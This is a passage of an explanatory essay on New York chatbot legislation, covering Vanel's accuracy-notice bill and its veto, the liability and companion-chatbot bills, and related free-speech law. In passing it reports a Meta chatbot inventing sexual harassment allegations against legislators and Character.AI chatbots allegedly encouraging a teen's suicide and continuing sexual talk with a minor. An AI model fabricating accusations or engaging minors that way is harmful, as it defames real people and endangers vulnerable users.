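Other legislators have gone further. In 2024 Alexander Kolodin, a Republican in the Arizona House, used ChatGPT to help write part of a bill on political deepfakes, which became law. McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that Monique Priestley, a Democrat in the Vermont House, regularly uses language models to summarize bills and look for precedents. While studying how other states protect the data they hold, Priestley learned from a model about California's State Information Practices Act. She then asked the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, about its work on the subject and introduced a bill based on the California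 law. Her method is better than Vanel's because she began with a problem, knew which law the idea came from and consulted people who understood it.

Maggy Krell, a Democrat in the California Assembly, planned to introduce an amendment to the state constitution on December 7, 2026, that would prohibit AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. Legislators could still use AI to research, compare and summarize laws, but a law would be invalid if AI had replaced human judgment in creating it. Two thirds of each house would have to approve the amendment before it went to the voters. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) mentions Vanel's bill among the precedents for using AI to write laws.

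The experts who spoke to NPR saw dangers in relying too much on AI. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, warned that legislators might never learn to write laws. Cary Coglianese, who teaches law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, thought they might stop working through problems for themselves. Calo also told McQue that models trained on existing laws may push new ones toward past practice. That worry is reasonable because A6896 closely resembles older statutes.

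But legislators have never written all their own bills. Staff draft many of them, and lobbyists write others that members adopt with few changes. Calo said that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation and that AI might do better than some of them. Coglianese thought AI could reduce mistakes and human prejudice. He also suggested comparing the errors that trained people and language models find in the same draft bills, which would be more informative than single trials like Vanel's.

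The main difficulty with Krell's amendment is deciding when AI has replaced human judgment. She did not explain who would decide this or how, and Calo said such a rule must specify what it forbids and to whom. Vanel's bill would be a hard case. The program suggested the subject and wrote the text, but his staff chose it over the other drafts, he agreed with its purpose, and legislators would have to vote for it. If those votes count as human judgment, the amendment would invalidate almost nothing. If they don't, a landlord who disliked the lease law could ask a court to strike it down, and the best evidence would be Vanel's own disclosure, which would give legislators a strong reason not to disclose their use of AI.

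## What would his chatbot bills do, and why was one vetoed?

Vanel's office had put an AI disclosure on the lease-copy bill, and in 2024 he began trying to require AI companies to give notices too. That April, reporters found that Meta's chatbot made up sexual harassment allegations against sitting New York legislators, including Vanel and Senator Kristen Gonzalez. In at least one case, it also made up a name for the accuser. Gonzalez, a fellow Queens Democrat, chairs the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee and has sponsored the Senate versions of Vanel's main chatbot bills.

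### The accuracy-notice bill

After the reports, Vanel's office checked eight common chatbots and found that only half consistently warned users that the answers might be wrong. On May 3, 2024, he introduced A10103, which would have required a warning that outputs "may be inaccurate and/or inappropriate," with penalties of up to $100,000. He said he wanted developers to build smarter systems, but added, "I also want people to understand that they're not perfect." City & State's *Bill to add AI disclaimers appears ready to pass this session* reported that both sponsors expected the bill to pass within days. But the Assembly had amended its version on May 28, so it no longer matched the Senate's. The Senate put off its vote, and A10103 never became law.

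Vanel tried again on January 27, 2025, with A3411, the accuracy-notice bill. The legislature narrowed it before passing it. Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026) describes the main changes. The legislature removed the word "inappropriate," leaving only "inaccurate," and cut the maximum fine from $25,000 to $1,000. It also replaced the required warning, which would "consistently apprise" users, with a clear and conspicuous "notice."

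Dropping "inappropriate" was an improvement because a company can check whether its system makes factual errors, but whether an answer is inappropriate depends on who is judging it.

Even with the lower fine, a company could owe a large total. The final text, which the New York State Senate's *Notices on generative artificial intelligence systems* (2025) gives in full, counts each user who doesn't get the notice as a separate violation, so a company that failed to notify a million New Yorkers could owe up to $1 billion. The text leaves unclear whether a user who opens the chatbot ten times without seeing a notice counts as one violation or ten.

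BillSponsor's *New York Assembly Bill 3411* shows that the Assembly passed the bill on January 28, 2026, and the Senate passed it on March 9. The Senate had already passed an earlier text of the companion bill, S934, and had to take it back and amend it. The combined vote was nearly unanimous. If Hochul had signed the bill, it would have taken effect 90 days later.

### The lobbying and the veto

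By the summer the trade groups had turned to the governor. NetChoice's *Letter of Opposition to New York A3411-A*, written against an earlier version, objected that the requirements were vague, that the definition of AI would cover a huge range of technologies and businesses, and that the label raised First Amendment concerns. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) asked Hochul on August 25 to veto the bill. CCIA (2026) argued that a voice-only system has nowhere to display a notice, and that people stop noticing warnings they see constantly, such as cookie banners.

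In its letter, CCIA criticized some words that the legislature had already removed, including "inappropriate" and "consistently." Its point about audio still applies to the final text, which requires companies to "display" the notice on a user interface. Its point about habit also applies, because many people who use a chatbot daily probably no longer notice the line at the bottom of the screen, and the bill would have done little for them. But the notice may still help new users, and it costs almost nothing to show.

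Hochul vetoed the bill on November 20, 2026. She objected to its substance, whereas in 2023 she had probably vetoed Vanel's study commission for lack of funding. She wrote that the bill took "an inflexible one-size-fits-all approach," because it required notices on every generative AI system regardless of context. The requirement would have applied even to artistic or expressive content that nobody intends as fact, which she thought might conflict with federal free speech protections. She also said she supported "thoughtful, smart guardrails on AI."

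Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reported that Netflix, the Motion Picture Association, and trade groups whose members include OpenAI and Meta had lobbied Hochul on the bill. The film industry was probably interested because the bill's definition of generative AI includes images, video and audio, and Troutman Pepper Locke read the bill as covering tools that a company uses only internally. A studio might have had to put the notice on software that only its own visual effects artists use.

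Hochul's point about context is fair, but the problem is smaller than she suggests. The notice would go on the tool's interface, not on the work someone makes with it, so a film would not need a label. Someone who asked an image generator for a dragon would see a warning that the image may be inaccurate, which is silly but not a serious burden. A harder case is a work like a video game that generates its characters' dialogue as people play, because the tool's interface is also the work of art.

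Vanel replied that he thought he had worked with the industry to find language "flexible enough to accommodate different types of platforms." He hoped he and the governor agreed that some disclosure was needed, and offered to negotiate over how to do it when the legislature returns in 2027. He bases his case partly on his finding in 2024 that disclosure practices were uneven, and they still are. According to Campbell, ChatGPT already shows a notice of this kind, while X's chatbot Grok has one in its terms of service but not on the screen where users type.

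The alternative to a veto was a chapter amendment, in which the governor signs a bill and legislators agree to pass changes to it the next year. Clark (2026), in *Full list*, counted 21 vetoes among the 61 bills Hochul had just considered. Hochul had negotiated chapter amendments for at least five of the 40 she signed. An exemption for creative tools would have suited that procedure well, but either the two sides couldn't agree on one or nobody pursued it far enough. Vanel would now have to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

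### When can a state make a business disclose facts?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts give businesses less protection than individuals when the speech concerns what they sell, because its main value lies in informing customers. The leading case is *Zauderer*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1985. Under *Zauderer* a state can require a business to disclose information about its own goods or services if:

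- the information is factual and uncontroversial;
- the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest of the state, such as informing consumers;
- the requirement doesn't unduly burden the business's speech.

If the disclosure falls outside this category, the state has to meet a stricter test. It usually must show that the law directly serves a substantial state interest and doesn't reach much further than necessary.

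New York is defending a similar notice in court. Under its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, sellers that use a customer's personal data to set that customer's price must state next to it, "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The National Retail Federation sued, arguing that the sentence is misleading and makes ordinary pricing look sinister. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case in October 2025. In the passages The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) reprinted, he called the statement "plainly factual," since the law applies only when the sentence is true.

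The retailers appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The New York Attorney General's *Brief for Appellee* (2026) notes that the court has upheld rules requiring chain restaurants to post calorie counts and manufacturers to disclose the mercury in light bulbs. The brief argues for one side, but those precedents are strong. In *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports the retailers, lists the appeal as pending.

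States sometimes lose these cases. The attorney general's brief discusses a warning that glyphosate, a weedkiller, was a "known" carcinogen. Another federal appeals court struck down that warning because scientists disagreed about whether it was true. In August 2026 the Second Circuit itself rejected a New York City law that made food delivery apps give restaurants their customers' names and contact details. Reuters' *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps' data unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the law required the apps to disclose information about their customers, not just about their own services.

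Vanel's notice looks much more like the calorie count than like either of these. It concerns the company's own product, and no serious developer denies that chatbots make mistakes. CCIA told Hochul that courts allow warning labels only when the science is "absolute and incontrovertible," as with cigarettes. This overstates the test, and a statement that outputs *may* be inaccurate would nearly meet even CCIA's version.

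The constitutional objection is stronger for creative tools. The pricing notice appears only when a seller has used personal data, whereas Vanel's would appear on every generative system, including those where accuracy is irrelevant. A judge could reasonably doubt that consumers learn anything from a notice that a poem may be inaccurate. Limiting the bill to systems that answer questions or give advice would remove most of this objection with very little loss of benefit.

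### The chatbot liability bill

A notice leaves the risk of a wrong answer with the user, but Vanel's liability bill, A222, would move some of it to the company. He filed it in January 2025, after an earlier version, A10494, had expired, and later amended it heavily. The amended text, in the New York State Assembly's *Liability for chatbot responses* (2025), makes the "proprietor" responsible, meaning any person, business or government body that owns, operates or deploys a chatbot. A developer that only licenses its technology to a proprietor is exempt. Before the amendment, the bill also exempted organizations with 20 or fewer employees, as the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A222* (2025) shows.

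The bill has one rule for financial and similar losses and another for physical injury. Under the first, a proprietor that uses a chatbot in place of a human representative, or otherwise as its agent, can't disclaim liability if the chatbot gives a user materially misleading, incorrect, contradictory or harmful information that causes the user financial loss or other demonstrable harm. The proprietor is not liable if it corrects the information and substantially cures the harm within 30 days of learning about it. Under the second rule, which has no 30-day exception, a proprietor can't disclaim liability for bodily harm to the user or anyone else, including self-harm.

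The bill requires proprietors to tell users that they are talking to a machine, but doing so is not a defense. The notice must be at least as large as the largest text on the website, which seems excessive because it would have to match even a big headline.

Suppose a traveler in Queens asks an airline's chatbot whether she can cancel a $600 ticket. The chatbot tells her she has 48 hours to get a full refund, but the airline's written policy allows only 24. She buys the ticket, cancels after 30 hours and gets nothing back.

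The airline is the proprietor because it deployed the chatbot to do the work of a service agent. The company that licensed the underlying model to the airline is exempt. The chatbot's answer was incorrect and contradicted the airline's formal policy, and the customer lost $600 by relying on it. The airline can't avoid liability by warning on the page that the chatbot may make errors. But if she complains and the airline corrects the chatbot and refunds her within 30 days, it owes her nothing more. If it refunds only $400, a court would have to decide whether it had "substantially" cured the harm.

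If the airline refuses, she can sue, but the bill should be clearer about what legal claim she would bring. The rules on financial loss and bodily harm forbid a proprietor to *disclaim* liability, which implies that some other law already makes it liable. The rules on companion chatbots instead state that the proprietor "shall be liable." Given this difference, a judge might conclude that the traveler still needs an ordinary claim, such as breach of contract or negligent misrepresentation, and that the bill only removes one of the airline's defenses. That would still help her, since a disclaimer is probably the first defense the airline would raise.

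It's also unclear whether she could recover from OpenAI if she had asked ChatGPT instead. OpenAI owns and operates the chatbot, but ChatGPT doesn't obviously stand in for a human representative of the company. The original bill covered chatbots that gave information "on behalf of the proprietor." The amended version dropped those words, which makes it easier to argue that the bill covers general-purpose chatbots.

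Neither bill would have helped Vanel much in 2024. An accuracy notice might have made some readers doubt the harassment story, but the liability bill compensates non-users only for bodily harm. A legislator whose reputation suffered would still have to rely on defamation law.

### Companion chatbots and minors

Vanel added rules on companion chatbots, which simulate a personal relationship, after families sued the company Character.AI. One lawsuit alleged that its chatbot had led a 14-year-old boy to take his own life. Vanel's office tested a Character.AI chatbot and found that it would continue a sexual conversation after the tester claimed to be 15. But in Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmaker targets companion chatbots to protect teens*, Vanel also said that companions "are not all bad" and could be useful to lonely older people and for mental health guidance.

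His bill regulates companion chatbots instead of banning them. A proprietor would have to use reasonable and feasible methods to keep its chatbot from encouraging self-harm and to detect users who express thoughts of self-harm. If it detected such a user, it would have to suspend them for at least 24 hours and show them a way to contact a crisis service. A proprietor that failed to take these steps would be liable to users who harmed themselves as a result. A proprietor that actually knew its chatbot was encouraging self-harm would be liable even if it had taken these steps.

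For users under 18, the company would need a parent's verifiable consent, and the suspension would last at least three days. If the company didn't follow these rules and its chatbot harmed a minor, the company would be strictly liable, so the family would not have to prove negligence. The attorney general would specify acceptable ways to check age, taking the company's size and resources into account. In most cases, the company would have to delete the age data immediately after the check.

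The crisis referral is easy to defend, but the suspension is more doubtful, because users who know that an honest message will lock their account may stop being honest or move to another chatbot. The bill contains no evidence that one day or three days is the right length. Its definition of a companion may also be too broad, since it lists "professional" and "official" relationships, and an ordinary assistant that remembers past conversations might qualify.

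A222-A has one cosponsor, Jen Lunsford, and was last recorded in the Assembly's Committee on Consumer Affairs and Protection. Gonzalez's companion bill, S5668, got further and was ready for a floor vote in March 2025, but Plural Policy's *S 5668* (2025) shows it went to the Rules Committee in June without a vote. BillTrack50's *NY S05668* (2025) lists it as back in committee since January 7, 2026.

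Some of the bill's ideas became law through the 2025–26 state budget. *Senator Kristen Gonzalez's Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget* (Gonzalez, 2025) credits S5668 and S934 as sources for the budget's companion chatbot rules. Operators must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and directing users to crisis services. They must also remind users that the chatbot is not human, at least once a day and during conversations longer than three hours. The attorney general enforces the rules, and the penalties go to a suicide prevention fund. The law took effect on November 5, 2025. It left out the parts of the bill that companies had most reason to fear, including liability to users and parental consent.

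The child-safety law that Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, is a separate measure. Gonzalez and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored it, and Gonzalez developed it with Attorney General Letitia James and the advocacy group Common Sense Media. It prohibits 12 categories of unsafe features, such as pretending to be human or encouraging self-harm, when a companion chatbot talks with someone under 18. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) reports that providers must offer more than one way to check age and that penalties can reach $25,000 per violation. The attorney general can also seek to have a chatbot shut down, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

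Vanel's bill would let a teenager use a companion chatbot with a parent's permission and make the company pay if it broke the rules and the teenager came to harm. The new law restricts what the chatbot can do with any minor, whatever the parents think, and relies on the state for enforcement. It should prevent more harm, because it applies before anyone is injured and doesn't depend on parents understanding the product. But its categories are broad. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that it was unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins. The law also does nothing for an adult who loses money on a false answer, so the first half of Vanel's bill is still relevant.

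The two laws and the vetoed bill suggest that Hochul will accept chatbot rules when they address a specific danger to a particular group of people. The notice Vanel proposed addressed a milder problem across all generative systems.

### The AI bill of rights and the oath bill

Vanel's broadest proposal is A3265, the New York artificial intelligence bill of rights, which he introduced on the same day as the accuracy-notice bill. It declares that the goals of the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* match the state's own. The New York State Assembly's *New York artificial intelligence bill of rights* (2025) lists eight rights and protections for people affected by automated decisions:

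- safe and effective systems;
- protection against algorithmic discrimination;
- protection against abusive data practices;
- control over one's own data;
- knowing when an automated system is in use;
- understanding how and why it contributed to an outcome;
- opting out of it;
- working with a human instead.

These would apply to systems that could meaningfully affect people's civil rights, equal opportunities, or access to things like health care, credit and government benefits. Developers would have to test such systems before releasing them and get independent evaluations for safety and discrimination. A tenant rejected by a screening program could demand an explanation, appeal the result and have a person consider her case promptly. Her right to opt out of the automated system beforehand is weaker, because it applies only "where appropriate," which the bill ties to reasonable expectations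 in each context.

Only the attorney general could enforce these rights, and the bill expressly bars individuals from suing. An operator that violated one would owe the state at least three times the damages it caused, so the rejected tenant would get no money from the penalty. This formula also works badly for some of the rights. If a company never explains a correct decision, the damages may be zero, and the penalty could then be zero too. A fixed minimum penalty would fix this. The rights are worth having, but the White House wrote the blueprint as guidance, and phrases like "reasonable expectations" are hard to enforce without more detail.

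Jacob Blumencranz, the Republican who joined the licensing bill, also cosponsored A3265. Its last recorded status is in the Committee on Science and Technology.

An older bill, A8105 of 2023, would have required users of certain generative or surveillance systems to swear oaths of responsible use, and companies to collect them. An oath might make a careless person think twice, but someone who plans to commit fraud with an AI system will readily lie under oath. Smith & Moses' *Requires the collection of oaths of responsible use* lists a Senate companion, S8206, and shows that A8105 got no further than the Assembly's consumer affairs committee. The bill expired at the end of 2024.
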